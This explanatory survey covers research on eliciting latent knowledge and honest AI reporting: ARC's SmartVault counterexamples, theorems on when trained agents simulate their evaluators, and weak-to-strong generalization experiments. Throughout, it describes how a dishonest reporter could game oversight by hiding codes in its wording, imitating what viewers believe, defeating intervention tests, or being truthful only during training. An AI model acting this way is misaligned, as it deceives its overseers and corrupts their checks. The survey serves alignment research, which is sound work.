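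**Usefulness to another AI.** If two scenes produce the same video but the diamond is gone in only one, only an honest reporter will give different answers for them. Rewarding reporters for varied answers doesn't work, because a reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick any story people would find believable. Many entrants proposed a stricter test in which a second AI must use the answers for some task, most often to guess the predictor's internal state. A reporter could pass by hiding a code in its wording. For example, twenty choices between "the diamond is there" and "the diamond's there" can distinguish a million states.

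Engineers could allow only a few answers and check them for consistency. The reporter would then have to put its code into answers about facts that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. Computing such a code while keeping the whole story believable may not be feasible, so this counterexample needs the further pessimistic assumption that it is. Engineers can easily leave out questions about the Moon, but tampering also prevents people from checking many facts about the vault itself, including whether any tampering occurred.

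In a related proposal, the predictor hands part of its work to a second AI that reasons as a person would, starting from the reporter's description of the scene. Even a false description could help with this. The reporter could describe an imaginary computer in the corner of the vault whose output determines what happens next. The second AI would then carry out whatever calculation the predictor needed, though the description would have almost nothing to do with the real vault.

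Engineers could encourage **continuity** by penalizing a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. Suppose robbers repeatedly put a screen with a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and half as long each time after that. By the tenth robbery, putting up the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and fits between two frames. An honest reporter gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth robberies, while a human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe".

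But a small change in the predictor's state can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" is a tiny edit that should make an honest reporter reverse its answer. Engineers might train the predictor to store its knowledge more smoothly, but small changes in the world can also have large effects, as when a slight change in a ball's momentum determines which side of a ridge it ends up on. The Alignment Research Center knew of no definition of continuity that avoided these problems, and the problems don't seem to require an unusually unfavorable predictor.

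Another AI could compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, keeping enough information to answer many questions but too little to reconstruct the video. A human simulator would then lack the information it needs. But the compressor could do the simulating itself, by working out which situations a viewer would consider possible and passing on a short code for one of them. This code can be shorter than an honest summary because it omits details that mean nothing to people.

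Taken literally, this would require the compressor to list every situation a viewer might imagine, which would be far too slow. The counterexample therefore works only if a fast approximation exists. The center expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

**Interventions.** The earlier test, which replaces the predictor's representation of the diamond, requires finding that representation first. Another proposal uses the reporter's answers to decide what to change. To test what would follow if the diamond were gone at noon, engineers look for the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer to "the diamond is gone." Then they rerun the later steps of the computation and ask more questions. If the reporter's answers are based on the predictor's actual representation of the diamond, the new answers should be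 consistent with one another. For instance, they should indicate that a guard who checks the pedestal at one o'clock finds it empty.

To pass this test, a human simulator could monitor one fixed spot in the predictor's state. While the spot looks normal, the simulator answers as a viewer would. If someone has altered the spot, the simulator treats the alteration as a signal to answer like a viewer who is imagining that the diamond is gone. Altering one spot is a smaller change than removing the diamond from the predictor's model of the world, so the search for the smallest change will find the altered spot.

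This trick would be harder if each answer could depend only on a few fixed variables. But a predictor might store its knowledge in a list, in whatever order it acquired it, and an honest reporter would then have to search the list. If a reporter can choose which variables to read, proposals that limit how much it reads have the same problem as the penalty on late variables, because determining what people will believe may take fewer variables than determining what is true.

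Some entrants suggested starting with a weak predictor, for which the honest reporter is probably the shorter one, and strengthening it gradually. Engineers would update the reporter at each step and penalize only the changes. Slightly updating an honest reporter should take fewer bits than replacing it with one that models the viewers.

This fails if the predictor acquires a completely new way of predicting. Even if the new method starts with only 1% of the weight in the predictor's forecasts, the honest reporter would immediately need a new dictionary. If that dictionary takes 12,000 bits and a human simulator takes 10,500, training will add the simulator. The reporter will then be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge. The predictor could avoid this by learning its own translation between the two methods, so the counterexample also has to assume that such a translation isn't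 useful enough to justify the bits it takes.

### The worst-case standard

Each of these counterexamples describes a predictor that could exist, whether or not it is likely. Christiano and colleagues compare their method to a game in which a builder proposes a way to train a reporter and a breaker describes a case where it fails. The failure has to be unambiguous. A robber who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off is a fair example, but a robber who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years is not.

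They chose this standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. The standard also lets them reject a bad idea much faster than an experiment would. Many machine learning researchers told them that such theoretical work gets too little feedback and is too weakly connected to real risks. They share some of these concerns but think the game does provide feedback, because they can usually tell whether they could make a counterexample precise.

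The standard suits someone who wants a guarantee, but an engineer with a particular predictor needs to know how likely failure is. Several of the counterexamples rely on both a gigantic predictor and human reasoning that is easy to imitate. Real networks are also messier than a single Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a caricature, that a method that works for a tidy predictor with up to 10<sup>9</sup> parameters might work for a messy one with up to 10<sup>12</sup>, since most of the messy one's parameters wouldn't belong to any one model of the world.

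They also thought that the penalties on time and late variables gave honest reporters a meaningful advantage, and that consistency checks made the time penalty more promising. If someone handed them a powerful AI with little warning, they would train many reporters with different data and combinations of penalties, and reject a plan if any reporter mentioned tampering. A reporter that fails will probably give the answer people would give, so even one alarming answer is worth taking seriously, unless training rewards reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing.

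If five reporters each had an independent 50% chance of being honest, the chance that at least one was honest would be 97%. But their chances aren't independent, because a single awkward predictor could make all five fail. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that this approach would work in straightforward cases, but expected that it would almost certainly fail for large models that had learned to run searches or learning processes of their own.

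A penalty could help even if the reporter it favors is dishonest. The reporter that stops early in the robber's scene still uses honest translation whenever its shortcut doesn't apply, so it contains a dictionary. If engineers could train the dictionary and the shortcuts as separate parts, they could keep the dictionary and discard the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues think the chance of improving the penalties enough for this is less than half.

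In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the overall outlook. His coauthors had different views.

### From penalties to explanations

The approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues in 2021 was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room now to be there a minute later. An honest reporter's answers might follow this pattern because the predictor has a neuron for the diamond's presence at each time and a strong connection between the two neurons. A human simulator's answers follow it because the simulator produces a story that people would believe. Engineers could favor the honest reporter if they could measure this difference, but nobody could say exactly what counts as a reason for consistency.

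The Alignment Research Center has since concentrated on that difficulty. On its website, the center still refers readers to the 2021 report for its broader agenda, but describes its current work as finding formal explanations of how neural networks behave. In 2025 it adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as doing better than random sampling at understanding what networks output.

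Sampling means running a network on random inputs and counting how often it gives each answer. If the network gives a certain answer 10% of the time, 100 runs will typically estimate this rate to within 3 percentage points, and 10,000 runs to within 0.3. A mechanistic estimate comes from analyzing how the network works. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* gives the very crude example of guessing that a network choosing among ten numbers will be right 10% of the time. The center hopes to show that better analysis can always compete with sampling for the same amount of computation. It is still working on very simple cases, including networks with random parameters and trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

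Christiano returned to the center as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says the center's researchers plan to find out mechanistically why a model does well in training, use this to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then train against any bad behavior they predict. For example, an explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He still expects explanations to help engineers reward answers according to what causes them, which is close to the 2021 idea. The center hasn't worked on this much recently because finding explanations at all is probably harder.

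The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true, but he gives the second less than even odds. At present, anyone who wants to know how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated math problems has to run it and count.

Choosing among explanations also raises the problem of priors again. David Matolcsi, who used to work at the center, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that an explanation of limited size must cover any scheming by the model, even though scheming doesn't affect its performance in training, while leaving out countless other details that don't affect it either. Matolcsi doesn't see what prior would achieve both. A researcher who had returned to the center replied in 2026 that it now has much clearer and bolder answers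 to most of these questions, but that Matolcsi might not find them more comforting.

Christiano gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance the center will find out within six to twelve months. He presents the work as a backup because he sees only a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

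## An evaluator who is never wrong in training: proofs about honest answers

The objections to these penalties each describe a particular kind of predictor. Friedl and colleagues proved more general results about what feedback on an AI's answers can and can't achieve. For their proofs, they used diagrams of causes and effects to define exactly what they meant by a hidden fact, a capable agent and an honest answer.

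### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues' main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and a question such as whether the sun was shining. They draw this as a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables joined by arrows. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for the AI's decisions, and diamonds for the reward it gets in training. An arrow into a circle shows what that fact depends on, and an arrow into a square shows what information the AI has when it answers.

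Sunshine affects the measurements, and the AI sees the measurements, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements and from the measurements to the answer. It has no arrow directly from sunshine to the answer, because the AI doesn't observe sunshine and can only infer it. This makes sunshine a *latent variable* for the AI. It is latent for the developers too, since they see the same measurements. They can't make the reward depend directly on sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward either.

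An AI can know more than people about something that is latent for both. Suppose a drone sends its operator all its camera and laser scanner data. Neither the drone nor the operator observes an obstacle's shape directly, but the drone can infer it from the laser measurements, which the operator can't interpret.

In this framework, an *agent* has a policy for answering questions under every possible change in circumstances. Suppose the wind gauge jams at "no wind", the agent learns of this, and someone checks the agent's answers against another weather station. A good agent would estimate the wind from the other measurements and from how windy it usually is, instead of repeating the gauge's reading. An agent is *robustly capable* if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under every such change. No real system is that good, so the theorems describe an ideal that better systems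 might approach.

An answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. Write *Y* for the variable in question, *o* for what the agent observes, and *P<sub>A</sub>* for the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world. The answer *y* is honest if

$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = y' \mid o)$$

for every other possible value *y*′. If the agent gives sunshine a probability of 60%, its honest answer is that the sun was shining, even though there is a 40% chance that this is false.

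This definition ignores how confident the agent is. A reporter that gave the diamond a 51% chance of being in the vault would count as honest if it answered "yes", even though the owners would want to know about the 49% chance that it was missing. Friedl and colleagues defined honesty in terms of best guesses because language models usually make plain assertions. They note that honesty would need another definition if the question asked for a probability.

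### When honest answers are true

The first result is that, under some conditions, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones. Someone with a perfect model of the world must be able to work out the answer from the agent's observations. The agent's answer must affect nothing except its reward. There must also be no single policy that is best in all circumstances, because if there were one, an agent could do well without learning how the world works.

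The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of Friedl's coauthors, which shows that an agent can do well under every change in circumstances only if it has learned a nearly accurate model of what causes what. Suppose the agent's expected reward always falls short of the best possible by less than *δ*. The probability it gives to the true answer is then at least

$$1 - c\,\delta,$$

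where *c* is a constant that depends on the diagram. Once *cδ* is below ½, the agent gives the true answer a probability of more than ½, so its best guess is true. If *c* were 20, an invented figure, the shortfall would have to be below 0.025.

The condition that answers affect only the reward fits a weather reporter better than the vault case, where people act on what the reporter tells them. Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension of the earlier theorem to cases where an agent's decisions have other effects.

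This result is useful because developers can't observe an AI's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers wherever they can check them. Even an agent that is unsure of the truth then does best by being honest. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the sun was shining, it expects to earn the reward 60% of the time by saying that it was, and no other answer will do better.

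Economists use similar methods to get people to reveal private information. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at $100 has no reason to bid $80, because they could lose to a bid of $90, which they would gladly have paid. They have no reason to bid $120 either, because they might win and have to pay $110. But this works only if the auctioneer hands over the painting. The vault's owners want honest answers even when nobody can check the answers and the reporter gains nothing by giving them. They therefore have to shape the reporter's aims, whereas an auctioneer takes the bidders' aims as given.

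### Mistakes that an agent can learn

In practice, the reward depends on an evaluator's verdict, which can be wrong. For example, the AI that judges whether code is correct might be 90% sure that a program contains a subtle bug. The engineer who checks its answers never notices bugs of this kind and will label the program correct. The AI therefore earns the reward by answering "correct", although it thinks this is probably false.

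Friedl and colleagues call a mistake *learnable* if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator.

Random mistakes are less harmful. Suppose another engineer recognizes every bug but records the wrong verdict at random one time in ten. If the AI is 90% sure of a bug, the chance that this engineer will label the program incorrect is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so the honest answer still earns the most.

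A more capable AI can give worse answers because it is better at predicting what people will say. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives an example in which two language models are asked what happens if you break a mirror. The less advanced model answers that the mirror is broken, while the more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck.

The theorem covers every robustly capable agent only because the definition of robust capability requires exact optimality. An honest reporter that disagreed with ten wrong labels in a million would fail that definition but still earn 99.999% of the possible reward. Actual training could easily produce such a reporter, particularly if the prior favored honesty strongly enough to outweigh the reward lost on those ten labels.

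### A faultless record

Suppose the engineer labels every program in training correctly. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may still produce a simulator of her if she would be wrong in at least one situation outside training. This condition hardly restricts the theorem, since every human evaluator makes mistakes somewhere.

The proof compares two goals: giving the answer most likely to be true and giving the answer the engineer will accept. On the training programs, the same answers satisfy both. An agent that pursues only the engineer's acceptance, and does so perfectly in all circumstances, therefore also achieves the first goal perfectly in training, so a method that would accept any robustly capable agent could produce this one. On programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, the agent still gives the answers she would accept, but they are all false.

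This is a case of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an AI remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal there. The simulator judges code as well as an honest agent would, but it uses that ability to predict the engineer. Making it more capable would therefore not make it honest.

A longer record of the same kind doesn't help. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a related limit on testing in general: an evaluator can certify only the distinctions it can draw.

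### What indifference means

The theorem about the faultless evaluator also requires the training method to be indifferent between robustly capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. They give the example of a method that keeps training until the agent reaches a certain level of capability, which isn't indifferent between a capable agent and an incapable one. But the honest agent and the simulator would both reach that level, so this kind of preference doesn't help select the honest one.

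Most of the proof shows that the two agents are equally good in training. The conclusion then follows almost directly from the definition of indifference, because a method that may produce either agent may produce the simulator. The proof is the formal counterpart of the earlier argument from Bayes's rule.

A prior that favors one of the agents isn't indifferent between them, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. So the theorem shows that developers need a prior or some other evidence to get an honest agent. It doesn't show that no prior or evidence would work. In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues state the result more broadly, for any feedback-based method that depends only on the agent's behavior. But two methods can give the same feedback and have different priors, for instance because one trains a smaller network. The proof doesn't rule out that one of these methods reliably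 produces honest agents.

The formal definition of indifference is also broader than the ordinary one, because it concerns what is possible, not what is equally likely. Suppose the honest reporter is 100 bits shorter than the simulator and training follows a strict simplicity prior. The odds in favor of honesty are then more than 10<sup>30</sup> to 1, but training still "may" produce the simulator. In that case the theorem shows only that the developers can't be certain of getting the honest reporter, and at those odds they don't need to be.

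The words "for all the developers know" matter too. If gradient descent strongly favored honest agents but nobody knew this, the developers would still have to treat it as indifferent between honest and dishonest ones. They would get honest answers but have no reason to trust them until they had evidence of the bias.

Friedl and colleagues suggest that such evidence could come from basing feedback partly on what researchers find inside the network. The method would then fall outside the class their abstract describes, because its feedback would no longer depend on behavior alone.

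### When both sides share the same concepts

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model of the world contains the same variables as the true diagram, and that questions refer to these variables unambiguously. They consider only questions about the values of variables, such as whether the sun was shining, and not questions about what causes what.

This assumption removes the ontology mismatch that makes an honest reporter's dictionary long. If the agent already has a variable for sunshine, it can answer honestly by looking up the most probable value. The impossibility result still holds, so a perfect match between human concepts and the agent's would not by itself make the agent honest.

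But the proofs don't address how simple either agent is, so they can't show whether a simplicity prior would help. Such a prior would count a long dictionary against the honest agent, and the diagrams don't represent that disadvantage. An ontology mismatch can also make it unclear what honesty means. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to honestly answer a question about a variable that matches nothing in your model of the world.

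### A rule that ignores the predictor

If developers need a prior, they also need to know what it should depend on. In March 2022 the AI researcher Leo Gao argued that a method guaranteed to find the honest reporter must take the predictor into account, and others have since expanded the argument.

We can think of training as two steps. The data first eliminate every reporter that gives a wrong answer, and then a rule chooses among the rest. Suppose two predictors forecast exactly the same videos. One represents that a robber has taken the diamond and left a screen in its place. The other represents only what the camera can see, with the diamond still on its pedestal.

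| | Predictor that tracks the theft | Predictor that tracks only the visible scene |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast video | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond on pedestal |
| Represents | Diamond gone | Diamond there |
| Honest answer to "Is the diamond there?" | No | Yes |
| Human simulator's answer | Yes | Yes |

A reporter that answers from the video is honest for the predictor that tracks only the visible scene, because that predictor represents nothing else about the diamond. For the predictor that tracks the theft, a reporter that answers the same way is a human simulator. People see the same videos and give the same labels in both cases, so a rule that ranks reporters without considering the predictor could choose this way of answering both times, even though it is honest for only one of the predictors.

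Such a pair of predictors is most plausible when the theft never affects a later video. If the diamond turned up in front of another camera, a predictor that had missed the theft would make a bad forecast. The example also requires the better-informed predictor to track something that doesn't improve its forecasts, which some definitions wouldn't count as knowledge.

One reader objected that attaching one predictor's reporter to a different predictor would produce gibberish, not a human simulator. That may well be true, since the two predictors could store their information quite differently, but the argument only requires using the same rule to choose a reporter for each predictor. For example, with the earlier invented figures, the rule "choose the shorter reporter" selects the honest reporter when there are five layers of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and human ones, and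 the simulator when there are six.

Gao's argument therefore counts against any penalty that depends only on the reporter's own structure, if the penalty is meant to work for every possible predictor. Someone could still use such a penalty successfully with a particular predictor if they had reason to think that predictor was favorable.

Taking the predictor into account is necessary for a general guarantee, but it isn't enough, as the Alignment Research Center's random-seed counterexample showed.

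Gao also considered two ways the problem might be manageable in practice. First, the concepts of real predictors might be close enough to ours that honest translation stays simple. Gao had become less optimistic about this, partly because a predictor with unlimited computing power would do best by simulating something like individual air molecules. Second, people might keep getting better at science with reasonable resources until they could work out the answers themselves. A reporter would then save them effort without telling them anything they couldn't have discovered.

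### When varied cases remove the ambiguity

Lang and Forré (2025) give a more encouraging result in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They want to use people's feedback, which is sometimes mistaken, to infer what those people value. In an early experiment they cite, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If we know that these people believed the hand was grasping the ball, we can infer from their feedback that they value grasping.

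Lang and Forré assume that a person scores each case by adding up its features as the person perceives them, each weighted by how much the person likes it. In one of their examples, an evaluator scores pieces of code and cares about four features. In this shortened version with invented scores, the evaluator has overlooked a security vulnerability in program C.

| Program | Vulnerability noticed | Syntax error noticed | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
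|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

From the first three programs, we can work out that validity is worth 3 points, a syntax error −2 and simplicity 1. But we can't tell what the evaluator thinks of vulnerabilities, because she hasn't noticed any. An AI that learned from her scores on these programs could conclude that she likes vulnerabilities. Program D shows that she doesn't, because its score of −2 is 3 points for validity and −5 for the vulnerability. We can then correct her score for program C, which should have been −2 instead of 3.

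In general, the ambiguity disappears if we can build every possible case out of the cases that the evaluator has scored. Write *λ*(*ξ*) for the list of features that a case *ξ* really has, and *ε*(*o*) for the list that the evaluator believes she sees in a scored case *o*. It is enough if, for every *ξ*, there are numbers *z<sub>o</sub>* such that

$$\lambda(\xi) = \sum_{o} z_o\, \varepsilon(o).$$

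For example, a simple, valid program with a vulnerability has the features of D plus those of B minus those of C. Its correct score is therefore −2 + 4 − 3 = −1, even though the evaluator has never seen such a program. Removing the ambiguity depends on the variety of the cases rather than their number, so a single program like D is enough to remove it even if a million programs like A, B and C would not.

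Prior knowledge can also remove ambiguity. Lang and Forré describe a hand that moves around a two-by-two grid and can press a button in one of the squares. The evaluator watches from below and can't tell the top row from the bottom one. She values only pressing the button, but her feedback would be the same if she also gave a point for pressing in a certain wrong place and took one away for pressing in its mirror image, because she considers the two equally likely and the points always cancel. If we know in advance that she doesn't care which way up the scene is, both places must have the same value, and the feedback then shows that this value is zero. No amount of feedback could show this without the assumption, which is trustworthy because it comes from knowing something about her.

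The main result requires us to know what the evaluator believes about every case she scores and what features every possible case really has. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify this exactly. They prove that a richer model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and has no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models but had not tested this.

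These requirements limit how useful the result is for the vault. It could show that people care about the diamond and not its picture, since they object when a robber takes the diamond in scenes they understand. But applying this to a new scene requires knowing whether the diamond is there, which is what the owners wanted a reporter to tell them.

The same mathematics shows why varying the scenes doesn't separate the two reporters. Suppose the predictor contains a number *d*, which is 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't, and a number *v*, which is 1 if viewers will think it is there and 0 if they won't. Let the reporter's answer be a weighted sum *ad* + *bv*. In every scene that people understand, *d* and *v* are equal, so any weights that add up to 1 fit all the labels, however much the lighting, the robbers or the time of day vary.

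One correctly labeled scene in which the viewers are wrong would determine these weights. If *d* is 0, *v* is 1 and the label is 0, then *b* must be 0 and the reporter is honest. The owners might get such a label by having someone secretly remove the diamond, but a reporter that isn't limited to *d* and *v* could still fit that label by simulating a better-informed viewer.

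## Language models trained by a weaker judge

When several reporters fit the labels, the result depends on which one training tends to produce. Researchers have measured this tendency in small networks, and have run larger experiments in which a model can copy a judge's mistakes or do better than the judge.

### How strongly networks favor simple functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) gave a small network random parameters and recorded which function it computed. The network takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output, so each function is a list of 128 answers, one for each combination of inputs. There are 2<sup>128</sup> such lists, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. They measured the complexity of a list with a Lempel-Ziv method, which shortens a string by referring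 back to earlier pieces of it. A list of 128 identical answers becomes very short, while a random list hardly shrinks. The functions that came up most often all had low complexity.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether this bias mattered by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range, which weakened it. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 answers and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit the training answers. Networks with the strong bias predicted simple functions well, and those with the weaker bias did much worse. Both kinds did badly on very complex functions.

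Even under the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function. That wasn't enough to make the network favor simple functions overall, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each bit also halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to compute a simple function or a complex one. If each bit divides the probability by only 1.8, functions that are 100 bits more complex are together almost 40,000 times as likely as the simple ones.

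Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with handwritten digits and small photographs, using a measure of complexity better suited to images. But these experiments measure simplicity in networks that start with random parameters, whereas engineers would train a reporter on top of a network that has already learned a great deal. A function that is very complex for a new network may need only a small change to a trained one, so the experiments don't show which reporter is simple for a large model. Mingard and colleagues also think that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases well beyond simplicity.

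A bias toward simplicity can also be too strong. The strongly biased networks most often learned a simpler function than the researchers intended.

### Copying the judge or doing better

*Pretraining* is the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* conjectures that pretraining can make the intended behavior the simplest fit even to imperfect labels, because the model already has the right concept and would have to learn the judge's mistakes separately.

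In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested something close to this. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels. If the larger model learned to imitate the small model, it would repeat its errors, as a human simulator repeats a human's, but if it used what it had learned in pretraining, it could be more accurate than the labels.

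A third model, as large as the second but trained on correct labels, shows how well the large model could have done. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which uses the same three steps, gives the measure of success as

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

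The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students | Reinforcing the student's own confident answers |
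| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% for some small gaps | Training models of intermediate size in between |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never more than 20% | First training on the replies without the preferences |

Reinforcing the student's own answers raised the typical share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest supervisor trained the largest student. The training target for each answer mixes the supervisor's label with the student's current answer, which is first rounded to yes or no. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70%, the student leans toward "no", and the student's answer has a weight of 0.75. The target for "yes" is then 0.25 × 0.7, or about 18%, so training pushes the student further toward "no".

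This method acts as a prior that favors the answers the model already tends to give, regardless of their length. It helps if those answers are true, but if the model tends to predict what people would say, the method would reinforce the wrong answer.

Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall before the student had seen every example once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the accuracy gap than training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

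The strong models probably had most of the right concepts from pretraining. The largest did about as well on many of the language tasks with five correct examples in a prompt as after full training on correct labels.

### When the judge's opinion is easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also varied how easily the student could learn the supervisor's errors. In one test, supervisor and student were simple classifiers that read the same model's representations of science questions, but the supervisor could use only some of the features. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it did little better than the supervisor. They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones, some of which they flipped at random to keep the error rate the same. The student became much more accurate than its labels. This agrees with the theorem by Friedl and colleagues on learnable mistakes.

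In a more extreme test with the large language models, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question giving the weak model's answer, then asked the student for its own answer. Students recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% without it. Reinforcing the students' own answers raised the recovery to only about 5%, compared with about 80% without the added sentence.

The students still had their knowledge from pretraining, but they could now find the judge's opinion by reading one word. This is close to the pointer argument, in which a human simulator only has to look up what a person would say. Having the right concept wasn't enough to make the students use it when the judge's opinion was this easy to find.

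A model trained on human writing is likely to learn how people go wrong, but the strong models in Burns and colleagues' main experiments were unlikely to have learned how smaller models do. Burns and colleagues regard this as a major difference between those experiments and the problem they care about. The main results may therefore be too optimistic about human judges.

They also worried that the pretraining text contained human answers to similar questions. To avoid this, they had an older image classifier, AlexNet, label photographs for a newer model that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The newer model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so it closed about 42% of the gap. A model can therefore surpass its judge using concepts it learned without labels, at least when it has no easy way to predict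 the judge.

### Pretraining helps, but more labels can hurt

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of checkpoints, or saved stages of pretraining, from two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Only students from later checkpoints surpassed their supervisors, and the change was fairly abrupt. Success also correlated with the extent to which a model stored concepts in a form that can be read with a weighted sum.

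Their theory represents the truth, the supervisor and the student as directions in a space with very many dimensions. A student that starts in a random direction is almost at right angles to the truth, and under their assumptions it learns nothing useful even from correct labels. Pretraining has to bring it close first. Once it is close enough, at a distance *r* from the truth, the weak labels pull it toward the truth with a strength of at least

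$$\mu r^2 - \varphi r,$$

where *μ* depends on how strongly correct labels would pull and *φ* is a limit on how far the supervisor's bias distorts the pull. This is positive only while *r* is greater than *φ*/*μ*. If *μ* is 0.5 and *φ* is 0.1, the student is sure to keep improving only until it is 0.2 from the truth. More labels from the same supervisor don't reduce *φ*. The errors in this model are completely learnable, since the supervisor's direction is one that the student could take.

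Several other studies warn against fitting weak labels too well. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the strong model's error and advises against training it too long. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether a student can outperform a teacher of the same capacity, and emphasizes the benefit of training on an intermediate number of examples. One of its settings is linear regression, where predictions are weighted sums. If the teacher has 100 weights, 100 suitable examples determine them all, so the student becomes an exact copy. With fewer examples, the student takes the smallest weights that fit, which can leave out some of the teacher's errors. The paper also cites a study of language models in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually erased the student's advantage, even when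 the student was much larger.

These results fit the earlier bit count for predictable labeling mistakes. They also mean that the student's success can depend on stopping training before it has learned to imitate the judge closely, which makes that success a fragile reason to trust a reporter.

A student may also learn from a weaker teacher before it has good concepts of its own. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) used smaller models as teachers during pretraining. These teachers improved students' accuracy on later tasks, but every smaller teacher made an 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting text like that in its training data.

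Another approach removes the errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict from the weak teacher's internal activity which of the teacher's labels are correct, then trains the student only on labels that look trustworthy. Each student can serve as the next teacher, and the gains accumulate. This should help wherever learnable mistakes are the main problem. In the SmartVault case, however, both reporters would fit even a perfectly filtered training set equally well.

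### Easy questions and hard tests

Training on correct answers to easy questions and testing on hard ones is closer to the vault, because the labels contain no errors. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which are rated for difficulty by how human players do on them. Models that trained only on easy puzzles, some rated no higher than 800, improved on the test puzzles overall, often including puzzles rated around 1,500. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did about the same as before training or slightly worse. On language questions, large models that trained on easy examples often did well across the full range of difficulty.

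Those tests contained no obvious rival to the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added rivals. They used Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, and methods that rely either on easy labeled questions or on no labels. For the easy-to-hard method, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to much harder material.

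In one test, the methods had to tell a correct solution to a school math problem from an incorrect one. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's opinion hurt accuracy more because it stands out more in the model's representations.

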